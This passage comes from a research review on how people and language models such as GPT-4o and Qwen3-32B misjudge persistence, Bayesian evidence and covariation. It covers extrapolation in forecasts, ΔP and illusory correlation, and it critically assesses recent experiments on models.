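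Chen and colleagues note that GPT-4o, like people, overreacts more when persistence is low. GPT-4o would show this pattern simply because its response hardly changes with persistence. Afrouzi and colleagues' participants did adjust to the series they saw, though not by enough, so GPT-4o adjusted less well than people. Its task was harder in one respect, since twelve values give only a rough idea of persistence, but even in a series that short, a persistence of −0.9 produces a visible zigzag.

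Another result from the same paper resembles an allowance for regression to the mean but may have a different cause. GPT-4o saw up to ten years of a stock's monthly returns and forecast the next month's return. Its forecasts rose by less than one percentage point for each one-point increase in the stock's past average. A forecaster who allowed for regression would show the same pattern, because a stock's past average is partly luck. However, GPT-4o almost never forecast a negative return. This raises the forecasts for poor performers, so forecasts rise less steeply with past averages even if the model doesn't account for luck. Its forecasts were also too high overall, averaging 2.0% a month, compared with 1.38% in the data it had seen.

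Qwen3-32B extrapolated from stock returns as well. Gao and colleagues gave it twelve months of returns for companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, from 2016 to 2024. Each extra percentage point of return in the latest month raised its forecast for the next month by 0.394 points. In the actual returns, an extra point in one month went with a return 0.048 points lower in the next, a weak reversal. This is stronger evidence of extrapolation than their simulated series provide, because random error in the forecasts cannot produce the forecasts' slope.

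Fine-tuning on actual returns from 2001 to 2011 changed the slope from 0.394 to −0.120. The sign was now right, so the model no longer extrapolated, but its forecasts reversed about two and a half times as sharply as real returns did. The forecasts also became too high, averaging 2.9% a month when real returns averaged 1.1%. The original model's forecasts had matched the real average.

### Naming a bias and avoiding it

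GPT-4o can describe the mistake it makes. When Chen and colleagues asked it which biases affect investors who use past returns to predict future ones, it listed and defined biases including extrapolation bias and recency bias. It could also summarise the research on how short-term returns reverse. But when they asked it to explain its own market forecasts, the main reason it gave was that recent returns had been positive. GPT-4o's own summary of these explanations mentioned upward momentum and investor confidence but not reversal.

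Reminders in the prompt helped only a little. In the market forecasts without a reminder, each extra percentage point of return in the latest month raised GPT-4o's forecast by about 0.092. Asking the model to choose an appropriate statistical model reduced this to 0.076. The most effective prompt described research on how investors extrapolate and asked whether the recent pattern was likely to reverse. It reduced the effect by about a third, to 0.062, but the forecasts still followed recent returns.

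Gao and colleagues found something similar with Qwen3-32B. Telling the model it was a sophisticated rational investor barely changed its results on the simulated series and slightly strengthened its extrapolation from stock returns, from 0.394 to 0.430. A paragraph that defined extrapolation bias and told the model to avoid it worked better, reducing the figure for stocks to 0.234. On the simulated series, this warning helped least where the error was greatest. At ρ = 0 the coefficient went only from −0.456 to −0.438, while at ρ = 1 it went from −0.260 to −0.150.

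Bini and colleagues instructed the twelve models to think like a rational investor when answering the ten belief questions. The share of rational answers rose by 3.3 percentage points on average, an effect at the edge of statistical significance. On three questions about gambles, they also added a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings on how people misjudge gambles and told the models to avoid those mistakes. Rational answers fell by about 29 percentage points compared with the short instruction alone. Those questions concern preferences, so the result may not carry over to forecasts, but it is a reason not to assume that describing a bias to a model will prevent it.

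Chen and colleagues and Gao and colleagues both argue that the bias comes from human writing in the training data and is stored in the model's parameters, where prompting cannot change it. The success of fine-tuning is consistent with this view but does not prove it, because fine-tuning can change a bias whatever its source. Neither group traced the bias to particular training text.

### When the problem supplies the numbers

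GPT-4o performs far better when the problem states the relevant probabilities. In *Who is More Bayesian*, Mu, Rawat and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's models a task from older experiments with people. Two thirds of the balls in cage A and half of those in cage B are marked N. The throw of a die selects one of the cages, with known odds. Someone then draws six balls from that cage with replacement, and the participant says which cage they probably came from.

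Suppose the die gives cage A a 30% chance and four of the six balls are marked N. The sample looks exactly like cage A, so anyone judging by resemblance would choose it. But cage B is the better choice according to Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Four marked balls out of six are about 1.4 times as likely to come from cage A as from cage B. Multiplying that by the odds before the draw, 3 to 7 or 0.43, gives odds of 0.60 for cage A, which is a probability of 38%.

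Updating a belief on noisy evidence is closely related to regression to the mean. In both cases, the right answer lies between what the evidence suggests and what one would have expected beforehand. If true scores and noise are both normally distributed, Bayes' rule gives exactly Kelley's formula.

Mu and colleagues scored the choices on accuracy and efficiency. Accuracy is the share of choices that agree with Bayes' rule. Efficiency is the chance of picking the right cage as a percentage of the best achievable chance, so mistakes in close cases lower it only slightly. In another version of the experiment, participants stated the probability of cage A instead of choosing a cage.

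| | Choosing a cage: efficiency | Choosing a cage: accuracy | Stating a probability: efficiency | Stating a probability: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 84.9% | 59.4% | 75.0% | 58.1% |
| GPT-4 | 96.0% | 77.7% | 93.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4o | 97.5% | 85.5% | 99.4% | 98.2% |
| People | 96.5% | 81.9% | 96.0% | 87.4% |

The efficiency figures are less impressive than they look. In an earlier run of the six-ball task, someone reasoning perfectly would have chosen the right cage about 70% of the time, so tossing a coin would have had an efficiency of about 71%. But GPT-4o was also more accurate than people, and the probabilities it stated were almost identical to the correct ones. In a limited test, OpenAI's later model o1 had an efficiency close to 100%.

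The models' written reasoning helps to explain the improvement. Mu and colleagues had another OpenAI model, o3-mini, grade 500 answers from each of the three GPT models against a checklist of errors, and they reviewed a sample of its grades by hand. GPT-3.5 often ignored the odds set by the die. GPT-4 generally recognised that Bayes' rule applied but made mistakes in the algebra. GPT-4o mostly got both right.

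GPT-4o reasoned almost perfectly about the cages but made human-like errors with Bini and colleagues' charts and Chen and colleagues' stocks. This may be partly because Mu and colleagues let the models write out their reasoning, while the forecasting tasks mainly required an answer in a fixed form. But adding "think step by step" to the market question had only a modest effect on GPT-4o. In Chen and colleagues' tests, o1-preview, an early version of o1 that reasons at length before it answers, extrapolated about as strongly as GPT-4o. So did Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

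A more likely reason is that the cage problem is clearly a probability problem and includes every number the formula needs. In the forecasting tasks, the model has to notice that the long-run average matters and then estimate persistence. Mu and colleagues replaced the cages and balls with ponds and fish, and accuracy hardly changed. But the new story still gave all the probabilities, so it tested only whether the setting mattered. Researchers have yet to remove the stated numbers from a single problem step by step, which would show where GPT-4o stops reasoning well.

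Test results usually resemble the forecasting tasks more than the cage problem. A report that one model scored 92 and another 85 rarely includes the test's reliability or the average of the group the models were picked from.

### What nobody has tested

All these experiments concern predictions. No published study appears to have given a language model a story like that of the flight instructors and checked whether it mentions regression. No study appears to have shown a model before-and-after results for cases picked for their extreme first scores and asked what caused the change, either. A model could forecast correctly and still explain the change wrongly, as the instructors did. The closest evidence is GPT-4o's explanation of its market forecasts, but it was justifying a prediction, not explaining a change that had already happened.

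There also appear to be no results on these tasks for models released in 2026. The newest models in the four studies, Qwen3-32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025. Newer models may well do better. On Bini and colleagues' belief questions, the large models of 2023 and 2024 were about 41 percentage points more likely to answer rationally than their predecessors, and about 24 points more likely than the small models of their own generation. The gap between large and small models matters because a developer with thousands of answers to grade has good reason to choose a small, cheap model. But better answers to textbook questions don't necessarily mean better forecasts. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten questions correctly and still overestimated persistence five steps ahead. Its successor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, extrapolated from market returns about as much as GPT-4o.

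## Covariation and how people misjudge it

A doctor who sees many patients recover after a treatment also needs to know how many recover without it before concluding that the two go together. When the supposed cause and the outcome are each simply present or absent, researchers arrange the cases in a two-by-two table with four cells, labelled a to d. This one shows 100 imaginary patients:

| | Recovered | Did not recover | Share who recovered |
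|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | a = 60 | b = 20 | 75% |
| Not treated | c = 15 | d = 5 | 75% |

A simple measure of covariation is ΔP ("delta P"), the probability of the outcome when the candidate cause is present minus its probability when the cause is absent:

ΔP = a/(a + b) − c/(c + d)

ΔP ranges from −1 to 1. For these patients it is 60/80 − 15/20 = 0. A set of cases with a ΔP of zero is called a null contingency. Researchers often test people, and recently language models, with null contingencies because any person or model that reports a link is wrong about the cases shown.

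The treatment nonetheless looks good on three quick checks. Cell a is by far the largest. Four times as many treated as untreated patients recovered (60 against 15). The cases consistent with the treatment working, a and d, outnumber the rest by 65 to 35. All three checks mislead because most patients had the treatment and most patients recovered.

The same numbers could come from red-teaming. Suppose 80 of 100 attacks on a chatbot used role-play. Of those 80, 60 succeeded, and so did 15 of the other 20. The success rate was 75% in both groups, so role-play made no difference, but someone who saw only the successful attacks would find role-play in 60 of 75.

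ΔP measures association, not cause, so equal recovery rates could hide a real benefit if doctors had treated only the sickest patients. It is also noisy in small samples. With only 20 untreated patients, one more recovery among them would move ΔP from 0 to −0.05.

### Counting joint occurrences

The Norwegian psychologist Jan Smedslund ran the best-known early experiments. *"The Concept of Correlation in Adults" Comes of Age* (Teigen, 2020) describes them in detail. Student nurses looked through 100 cards, each standing for one patient, and judged whether a symptom was related to a disease. In the simpler of two experiments, each card showed only whether the patient had the symptom and whether they had the disease. The nurses could rearrange the cards and take notes.

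Of the patients with the symptom, 37 had the disease and 17 did not. Of those without it, 33 had the disease and 13 did not. The disease was slightly less common with the symptom (69%) than without it (72%). But 24 of the 28 nurses said that the symptom and the disease were related, two said they were not, and two gave up. The nurses' usual reason was that the cards with both symptom and disease were the largest group, or a large one. Only five nurses sorted the cards into the four groups, and none made notes.

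Smedslund (1963) concluded that adults without statistical training have no adequate concept of correlation. To the extent that they reason statistically at all, he wrote, they tend to rely only on how often two things occur together.

Later work supports a weaker conclusion. Beyth-Marom (1982), in *Perception of correlation reexamined*, points out that Smedslund's instructions directed attention to cell a by asking whether the symptom was one to "pay attention to" when deciding whether a patient had the disease. In another early experiment, on cloud seeding, the instructions mentioned both seeding followed by rain and no seeding followed by no rain, and participants relied on those two cells. When researchers repeated Smedslund's main experiment in the 1990s, participants clearly distinguished sets of cases that had the same number of joint occurrences but different correlations.

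However, better instructions do not solve the whole problem. Beyth-Marom cites an experiment by Shaklee and Tucker in which the question asked people to compare how likely an outcome was under two conditions, but only 42% used the correct rule. Another 35% compared the cases that fit a relationship with those that didn't, which gives the wrong answer for the 100 patients above.

Beyth-Marom also tested what people think the word "relationship" means. She asked 273 volunteers to choose among five interpretations of a sentence reporting a strong relationship between two variables. Only about one in eight chose the comparison of two percentages that defines a correlation. When the variables were a symptom and a disease, about a third chose one of the two narrowest readings, such as "many had the symptom and the disease". Fewer than 6% did so when the variables were an animal's skin colour (light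 or dark) and the temperature of its territory (high or low). Beyth-Marom explains the difference by suggesting that people see the absence of a symptom as a non-event but give light and dark skin equal status.

### Frequent outcomes

In *Judgment of Contingency Between Responses and Outcomes*, Jenkins and Ward (1965) asked people how much control they had over what appeared on a display. On each of 60 trials, a participant pressed one of two buttons and saw one of two outcomes. After the last trial, the participant rated their control from 0 to 100, having been told that some problems might allow no control.

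In the first experiment, one group of telephone company employees tried to make a "score" light appear as often as possible. The other group tried to learn to produce either of two neutral symbols at will. The table gives the median ratings given by the people who pressed the buttons.

| Probability of the first outcome, with each button | ΔP | Control rating: trying to score | Control rating: trying to produce either symbol |
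|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 and 0.13 | 0 | 0 | 55 |
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0 | 20 | 30 |
| 0.80 and 0.80 | 0 | 72.5 | 50 |
| 0.80 and 0.50 | 0.3 | 55 | 40 |
| 0.80 and 0.20 | 0.6 | 55 | 65 |

The buttons did nothing in the first three problems, but people trying to score still rated their control at 72.5 when the light came on in 80% of trials. That was higher than their rating for the problem in which the buttons had the most effect. This is the outcome-density effect, in which the more often an outcome occurs, the more strongly people believe that something is causing it, even if ΔP stays the same.

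The number of successes also explains the rating of 55 in the top row, which looks like an exception. Participants in that group announced before each trial which symbol they wanted. They tended to ask for the one that appeared in 52 of the 60 trials, so they got what they wanted in 39 trials on average. Across both groups, ratings correlated 0.70 with the number of successes. When Jenkins and Ward held successes constant, the correlation between ratings and the actual contingency averaged 0.13 and was never statistically significant.

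Poor memory does not explain the effect. People who kept records during the task were no less influenced by successes, and neither were people who only watched. In a follow-up, Jenkins and Ward gave participants finished tables of results. The median rating was 77 for a table with 48 successes and a ΔP of 0, but 50 for a table with 40 successes and a ΔP of 0.7. During the experiments, participants who had taken a statistics course gave ratings similar to the others'.

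In a third experiment, 24 students first worked through one example of strong control and one of no control, and were told the right rating for each. Some got examples with about equal numbers of successes, to break the habit of judging control by the number of successes. This weakened the link between ratings and successes but didn't make the ratings follow the real contingency.

Jenkins and Ward also asked all 102 participants about someone who makes the same response on every trial and always gets the same outcome. These trials don't show how much control the person has, because cells c and d are empty. Only 30 participants said they were uncertain, and 49 answered "complete control".

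Jenkins and Ward suggest that people compare their successes with an expected baseline of zero. This works well in everyday life, where lights rarely come on until someone flips a switch. Their two-button task may have been unusually misleading because one outcome or the other appeared whichever button people pressed. *Judging Response-Outcome Relations* (Wasserman and Shaklee, 1984) cites an experiment in which participants could either press a single button or leave it alone. The effect was smaller but did not disappear.

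### How much each cell counts

Of the four cells, cell a has the most influence on people's judgments and cell d the least, with b and c in between. McKenzie and Mikkelsen (2007), in *A Bayesian view of covariation assessment*, call this probably the most robust result in the field. People's own accounts show a similar order. Teigen reports a study by Crocker in which 77% of participants said they needed cell a to judge a relationship, 60% said b, 40% said c and 26% said d.

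People's descriptions of how they judge contingencies are poor evidence of how they do it, even when the method they describe is correct. Wasserman, Dorner and Kao (1990), in *Contributions of specific cell information to judgments of interevent contingency*, asked the same people to rate the importance of the four cells of the contingency table and to judge contingencies. Those who rated the cells as equally important still gave most weight to cell a in their judgments, followed by b, c and d.

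A person who weights the cells unequally may still be using all of them. In *Assessment of an Information Integration Account of Contingency Judgment*, Kao and Wasserman (1993) examined participants who did not use the correct rule. An averaging model, which treats a judgment as a weighted average of the available evidence, could account for about 70% of these participants when they saw the cases one at a time and about 80% when they saw a summary table.

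The weights also depend on what people expect to find. In *Multiple Methods for Examining Biased Information Use in Contingency Judgments*, Levin, Wasserman and Kao (1993) found that people who expected a positive relation gave more weight to cell a than people who expected a negative one did.

### Three sources of illusory correlation

An illusory correlation is an association that people see in data that do not contain it, or a weak association that they overstate. It can have at least three causes.

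Expectations led people to misjudge covariation in Loren and Jean Chapman's studies of projective tests, in which psychologists interpret what patients draw or what they see in ambiguous pictures. Some clinicians believed, for example, that suspicious patients draw people with unusual eyes. As McKenzie and Mikkelsen recount, the Chapmans showed untrained participants 45 drawings of people, each paired at random with statements about the supposed artist's symptoms. The participants reported the same links as the clinicians, and they tended to see some of these links even when the Chapmans made the real relationship negative. Since people with no clinical experience made the same mistakes, agreement between the clinicians was weak evidence that the links were real. In a later study, strong expectations also made people worse at noticing relationships that did exist.

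In a 1976 experiment by David Hamilton and Robert Gifford, the illusion arose even though participants had no prior beliefs about the groups. They read 39 statements about acts by members of two groups, called only A and B. Members of Group A performed 18 desirable acts and 8 undesirable ones, and members of Group B performed 9 and 4. The proportions were identical, but participants attributed about half of the undesirable acts to Group B, which had committed a third of them. When Hamilton and Gifford made desirable acts the rarer kind, participants attributed too many of those to Group B, so the effect was not simply a dislike of the smaller group.

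Hamilton and Gifford thought that a rare act by a member of a rare group stands out in memory. The psychologist Klaus Fiedler and others later offered an explanation that resembles regression to the mean. If memory is noisy, people's estimates for each group will drift towards an even split between good and bad acts, and further for Group B because people have seen fewer examples of its behaviour. Group B then seems worse than Group A when most acts are good, and better when most are bad.

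Fiedler and his colleagues also studied pseudocontingencies, in which people infer a link from overall frequencies alone. If most patients had a treatment and most patients recovered, people tend to conclude that the treatment goes with recovery. They can do this without seeing any case where both facts are known, so this differs from relying on cell a. If we knew only that 80 of the 100 patients above had the treatment and 75 recovered, ΔP could be anywhere from −0.31 to 0.94. Researchers are still discussing whether the inference can ever be reasonable. In a dissertation, Bott criticises one standard for judging it and proposes a Bayesian alternative.

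### When the habits make sense

McKenzie and Mikkelsen argue that people who give most weight to joint occurrences are often reasoning well. Psychologists usually ask participants to describe the cases in front of them, and for that purpose ΔP or a similar measure is correct. But participants may be trying to judge whether the two things are related in general. If so, they would be right to give more weight to rarer cases, because those are more informative.

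Suppose a symptom and a disease each occur in 10% of people, and the question is whether they are unrelated or have a correlation of 0.5. If they are unrelated, 1% of people will have both (0.1 × 0.1), compared with 5.5% if the correlation is 0.5. A patient with both is 5.5 times as likely if the correlation is 0.5, and this likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence.

| Observation | Probability if unrelated | Probability if the correlation is 0.5 | Likelihood ratio |
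|---|---|---|---|
| a: both present | 0.01 | 0.055 | 5.5 |
| b: symptom only | 0.09 | 0.045 | 0.5 |
| c: disease only | 0.09 | 0.045 | 0.5 |
| d: neither | 0.81 | 0.855 | 1.06 |

An observation with a ratio of 1 would provide no evidence. A healthy person without the symptom has a ratio close to 1 and is almost worthless as evidence, while a patient with both the disease and the symptom is very useful. People weight the cells in the same order. McKenzie and Mikkelsen prove that a joint presence is more informative than a joint absence whenever the probabilities of the two things add up to less than 1. They argue that this is the normal situation because people mostly have names for the less common category, such as red things or people with a fever.

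Under this account, people should prefer cell d when absence is rare. In McKenzie and Mikkelsen's first experiment, 160 students learned that a genotype and a personality trait were both present in either 10% or 90% of people. They then chose whether a person with both or a person with neither was stronger evidence of a link. The person with neither was the choice of 16% of students when presence was rare and 39% when absence was rare. The shift was in the predicted direction, but most students still chose the person with both.

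In the second experiment, half of the 306 students judged a familiar question, whether emotional disturbance is related to dropping out of school. Some read records listing whether each pupil was disturbed and had dropped out, while others read the same records relabelled to list whether the pupil was healthy and had graduated. Under both labellings, most chose the disturbed dropout as the stronger evidence of a relationship, even when that pupil's record said "no" to both questions. The other students, who judged unfamiliar genotypes and personality types, tended to choose the record that said "yes". McKenzie and Mikkelsen interpret this tendency as a default assumption that whatever people name is rare. A habit of attending to "yes" would produce the same choices on the unfamiliar subjects, but it could not explain the answers about school dropouts.

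The defence explains the weighting of cells a and d well. It also makes the influence of expectations look less like an error, since Bayes' rule requires people to combine new evidence with what they already believe. On this view, people who report a link in a laboratory may be reasonably assuming that experimenters show them related things. McKenzie and Mikkelsen cite a study in which participants were much more likely to recognise the absence of a relationship after the instructions mentioned that there might be none.

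This explanation works much less well for the outcome-density effect. Jenkins and Ward also told their participants that they might have no control, and their ratings still rose with the number of successes. The successes were not rare either, and someone who sees a light come on in 80% of trials has no reason to keep assuming that it rarely comes on.

The conclusion about the 100 patients depends heavily on this assumption. If we wrongly assume that treatment and recovery each occur in 10% of people, and multiply the likelihood ratios for all 100 cases, the result overwhelmingly favours a correlation of 0.5. If we use the frequencies in the table, 80% and 75%, the same calculation favours no relationship by about 70,000 to 1. A Bayesian who noticed how common treatment and recovery were would therefore reach the same conclusion as someone using ΔP.

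Expectations must also be accurate to improve a judgment. McKenzie and Mikkelsen acknowledge that the expectations in the Chapmans' studies may not have been accurate. They add that people sometimes agree to set prior beliefs aside, as jurors must when judging a defendant. An analyst who must report what happened in one set of test results is in a similar position.

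## Whether language models misjudge covariation

Researchers have adapted two classic covariation experiments for language models. In the first, models read lists of patients whose treatment made no difference to their recovery, then rated how well the treatment worked. In the second, they read about two groups with the same proportions of good and bad behaviour and chose between them. The models did badly on the first task. Their answers to the second are harder to judge, because the researchers counted a preference as an illusion even though good statistics can justify it. Neither experiment used models as graders, so the evidence about graders is again indirect.

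### From headlines to patient records

In the first study in this line of research, *Are UFOs Driving Innovation?*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2024) collected 100 research abstracts about absurd correlations, such as one between UFO sightings in Utah and the number of American patents. They asked three models to play a journalist and write a catchy headline for each. GPT-4o-Mini implied a causal link in 35% of its headlines and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 34%, compared with 22% in an earlier study of press releases by human writers. All three models wrote more causal headlines when the user wrongly described the relationship as causal.

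A longer follow-up by Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues (2024), *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, used 1,000 abstracts and found exaggeration rates of 35.4% for GPT-4o-Mini, 28.9% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 17.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But the headline test doesn't measure how well models judge covariation, because the abstracts had already reported a correlation and the models only had to describe it without exaggerating.

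The follow-up also included a contingency task, which Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) developed in a shorter paper with the same main title. They generated 1,000 null contingencies, each a list of 20 to 100 patients that showed who took a medicine and who recovered. The model played a doctor or medical researcher and rated the treatment's effectiveness from 0 ("non-effective") through 50 ("quite effective") to 100 ("totally effective"). It had to reply with a number and nothing else. The correct answer was always 0. These are the results of ten runs per scenario:

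| | Median rating | Mean rating | Share of ratings that were 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Mini | 75.7 | 75.7 | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50 | 40.5 | 4.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45 | 33.1 | 20.5% |

### What the high ratings could mean

Medical knowledge does not explain these ratings. Some scenarios involved real drugs, and knowing that paracetamol reduces fever could justify rating it above 0 regardless of the list. But others involved invented treatments, such as "Glimber" for "Drizzlemorn" disorder, and the models rated those slightly higher, if anything.

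Small samples explain only part of the problem. In the one scenario that the paper prints in full, 26 of the 32 patients took the medicine, and half of each group recovered. With only six untreated patients, the medicine might still have a moderate effect. Someone who assumed beforehand that it could do no harm, but otherwise considered all recovery rates with and without it equally likely, would expect after seeing these results that it raises the recovery rate by about 15 percentage points. The models' average ratings were well above that.

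The models may have ignored the untreated patients. In the printed scenario, a model that reported only the recovery rate among treated patients would answer 50, which was Claude's median rating. That would be a true covariation error, since it leaves out cells c and d. However, 50 is also the middle of the scale, and a model might choose it to avoid committing itself. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that models may avoid extreme answers, and here the only correct answer was at the end of the scale.

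Another possibility is that the models miscounted. *Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (2025) reports that models do much worse on probability problems when they get raw observations instead of frequencies, especially when there are many observations. Giving the models a completed two-by-two table would have separated counting errors from errors of judgment. When Jenkins and Ward gave people such tables, they found that people still misjudged covariation.

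The printed scenario also has features that could encourage the illusion. Most of the patients took the medicine, and a study cited in *Two base rates, two weights* (2026) links a frequent supposed cause to biased judgments of contingency in people. The first 13 patients on the list all took the medicine and recovered, which might create a strong first impression. Carro and colleagues suggest testing the effect of order in future work.

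The paper has some reporting errors. It describes the scale as 1 to 100 but then defines 0, and the printed prompts use 0 to 100. Its summary of the 32-patient scenario has 13 of 16 treated patients recovering, which doesn't match the list, though ΔP is zero in both. It gives Gemini's median as 45 in one place and 50 in another. The means and standard deviations for ten runs with random variation are identical to those for a single run with almost none, which looks like a copying mistake. A further run at the models' default settings gave similar averages, so these errors probably don't change the overall result.

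A more important limitation is that ΔP was zero in every scenario. The results therefore can't distinguish a model that answers 75 whatever the data from one that follows ΔP closely but rates everything too high. The difference matters because the second model could still rank treatments correctly, while the first would be useless for finding links. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) reviews research in which people's ratings of causal strength rose strongly with ΔP. Carro and colleagues did not test whether the models' ratings do too, and they had no human group for comparison.

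The three models, all from 2024, also had to answer at once, without reasoning in writing. They credited useless treatments under that condition, but the experiment didn't test how well they would have done if they could first count the patients and compare the two recovery rates.

### Two groups with the same record

In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested newer models and about 100 people on each task. Their first task used the same numbers as Hamilton and Gifford's experiment on illusory correlation. Participants read 39 statements about animals in two groups. The larger group performed 18 desirable acts and 8 undesirable ones, and the smaller group performed 9 and 4. Participants then chose which group they would like a teammate from.

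In the second task, participants chose which of two companies' stock to buy. One company had 16 positive and 8 negative reports, and the other had 8 and 4. In both tasks the two options had the same proportion of positive statements, so Mai and colleagues expected an unbiased judge to choose each option half the time. They counted a preference for the group or company with more statements as an illusion, in which people or models associate frequent good news with whatever they have read about most. This resembles a pseudocontingency, a link inferred from overall frequencies.

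Nine models each did every task 100 times. The last column of the table gives results for a third task, in which participants rated from 1 to 7 how likely it was that two events were connected.

| | Chose the smaller group | Chose the company with fewer reports | Average rating of a connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 46% | 40% | 4.34 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4% | 6% | 4.44 |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 21% | 5.89 |
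| GPT-5 | 13% | 9% | 5.54 |
| GPT-5.2 | 12% | 43% | 6.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 17% | 48% | 5.94 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 28% | 37% | 4.14 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11% | 66% | 5.12 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 32% | 30% | 4.58 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 17% | 23% | 6.46 |
| Average of the models | 15% | 31% | 5.37 |

Mai and colleagues conclude that language models are more prone to the illusion than people. The difference was large and consistent in the animal task but not in the investment task. In the investment task, three of the nine models chose the less-described company more often than people did, and the average model differed from people by less than two standard errors.

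The percentages are also a poor measure of how strong a preference is. A hundred people have different tastes, so they will split between two nearly equal options, whereas running one model a hundred times is more like asking one person the same question a hundred times. If that person slightly prefers the larger group, they may choose it almost every time. GPT-4o's 5% therefore shows a consistent preference, but not necessarily a strong one.

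The instructions may also have encouraged quick judgments. In the animal task, Mai and colleagues told participants to decide "based solely on this general impression" and said there was no right or wrong answer. A model that tallied the statements would not have followed the first instruction.

### Whether an even split is the right answer

Both groups had the same observed share of desirable acts, 69%, but the larger group may still be the better choice. Each group's true share is unknown, and the 13 statements about the smaller group are weaker evidence than the 26 about the larger one. Someone who allows for regression to the mean will therefore move the smaller group's estimate further towards the average. If that average is below 69%, the larger group will have the higher estimate.

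Bayes' rule shows by how much. Suppose we start with a uniform prior, meaning that we consider every possible share of desirable acts equally likely. The estimate after seeing the evidence is then the same as if we had added one desirable and one undesirable act to each group's record:

larger group: (18 + 1)/(26 + 2) = 19/28, or 67.9%

smaller group: (9 + 1)/(13 + 2) = 10/15, or 66.7%

This is Kelley's formula with a mean of 50% and a reliability of 26/28 for the larger group and 13/15 for the smaller one. A judge who always chose the group with the higher estimate would choose the larger group every time. Mai and colleagues would score that judge as having the strongest possible illusion, even though the judge had made an allowance for chance that people often fail to make.

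Which group someone should prefer depends on their prior. Someone who expected animals to behave well about 80% of the time would raise both estimates, the smaller group's by more, and so should choose the smaller group. An even split is the right benchmark only for someone who cares only about the observed proportions or whose prior average equals them.

One of the three control experiments seems to answer this objection. Mai and colleagues gave the larger group a slightly worse record, with 16 desirable and 8 undesirable acts (66.7% desirable), compared with 9 and 4 (69.2%) for the smaller group. Four models still chose the smaller group in only 22% to 35% of runs. In the investment version, three of the four also favoured the company with more reports, even though a slightly smaller share of its reports were positive. The researchers take this as a sign that the amount of information can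 outweigh a better record.

However, whether this is a mistake also depends on the prior. A uniform prior now favours the smaller group, but a stronger prior, Beta(5,5), favours the larger one. The stronger prior treats shares near 50% as more likely and has the same effect as adding five desirable and five undesirable acts to each record.

| Records compared (larger group, smaller group) | Prior | Estimate for the larger group | Estimate for the smaller group |
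|---|---|---|---|
| 18:8, 9:4 | Uniform | 67.9% | 66.7% |
| 18:8, 9:4 | Beta(5,5) | 63.9% | 60.9% |
| 16:8, 9:4 | Uniform | 65.4% | 66.7% |
| 16:8, 9:4 | Beta(5,5) | 61.8% | 60.9% |

The estimates switch order when the prior is equivalent to observing about three acts of each kind. Nothing in the task makes such a prior unreasonable. The observed records differ by only 2.5 percentage points, a very small difference for samples of 24 and 13 statements.

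The other two controls are more informative. In both, each group had 13 statements. The groups had the same record in one control, and records of 7 to 6 and 9 to 4 in the other. The table gives the results for the animal task.

| | Same record, 26 and 13 statements: chose the smaller group | Same record, 13 statements each: chose the originally smaller group | 13 statements each, records of 7:6 and 9:4: chose the worse group |
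|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5% | 37% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 12% | 41% | 29% |
| Llama 3 8B | 17% | 52% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 32% | 48% | 39% |

The models could clearly use proportions when the amounts of evidence were equal. But GPT-4o chose the larger group in 95% of runs of the original task and the better-behaved group in only 70% of runs of the last control. A judge following the uniform-prior estimates should care far more about the difference in the last control, where the better-behaved group's advantage was 13.3 percentage points, than about the difference in the original task, where the larger group's advantage was 1.2 points.

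GPT-4o preferred the originally larger group even when both groups had 13 statements, which complicates the comparison. The label "Group A" or some of the particular acts may have caused this preference. After adjusting for it, doubling the evidence about one group shifted GPT-4o's choices by 32 percentage points, and the large difference in behaviour shifted them by at most 33. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 29 and at most 30. This is better evidence of a mistake than the comparison with an even split, but it is not conclusive, because a cautious judge might prefer a group simply because it knows more about it.

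The models' explanations suggest that they were counting good acts rather than being cautious. Mai and colleagues classified the explanations of three open models and found that the models tended to treat a larger number of positive statements as a sign of a better group. DeepSeek's model often used a framework that equated quantity with quality, while Llama and Gemma often relied on an overall impression. But a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, just as people's accounts of how they weight the four cells often don't match their judgments.

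### Ambiguous events

The third task contains two short stories. In one, emails between your boss and a colleague increase sharply the day before you are refused a promotion. In the other, the owners of three competing construction companies stay at the same bed and breakfast, and all three companies later raise their prices. People and models rated the possible connection from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("a great deal"), with 4 meaning "uncertain". The average rating was 4.34 for people and 5.37 for the models.

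Mai and colleagues treat 4 as the correct rating, but the stories contain evidence. Three competitors are more likely to meet and then all raise their prices if they agreed on prices than if they did not. A rating above 4 may therefore be sensible, depending on how common price-fixing is. Each story also describes only one case, which is not enough to calculate a ΔP.

The controls show that the models responded to the strength of the evidence. Mai and colleagues rewrote the stories so that the order of events ruled out the suspected connection, for instance by having the promotion decision come before the emails. Four models' average ratings fell to between 2.55 and 2.67. When the stories included direct proof of a connection, the ratings rose to between 6.61 and 6.98. GPT-5.2 rated the ambiguous stories 6.24, much closer to its rating for proof than to the midpoint of 4. That looks overconfident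 even if the correct rating is above the midpoint. GPT-5.2 also averaged 6.17 across a set of ten stories, so the result was not specific to these two.

### Reasoning, reminders and steering

Mai and colleagues found that adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompts reduced these tendencies but did not remove them. The models had chosen the smaller group of animals 31 percentage points less often than people did, and this gap shrank to 20 points. In the investment task, the gap shrank from 9 points to 6. The models' average rating of the ambiguous events fell from about 24% above people's to 11% above.

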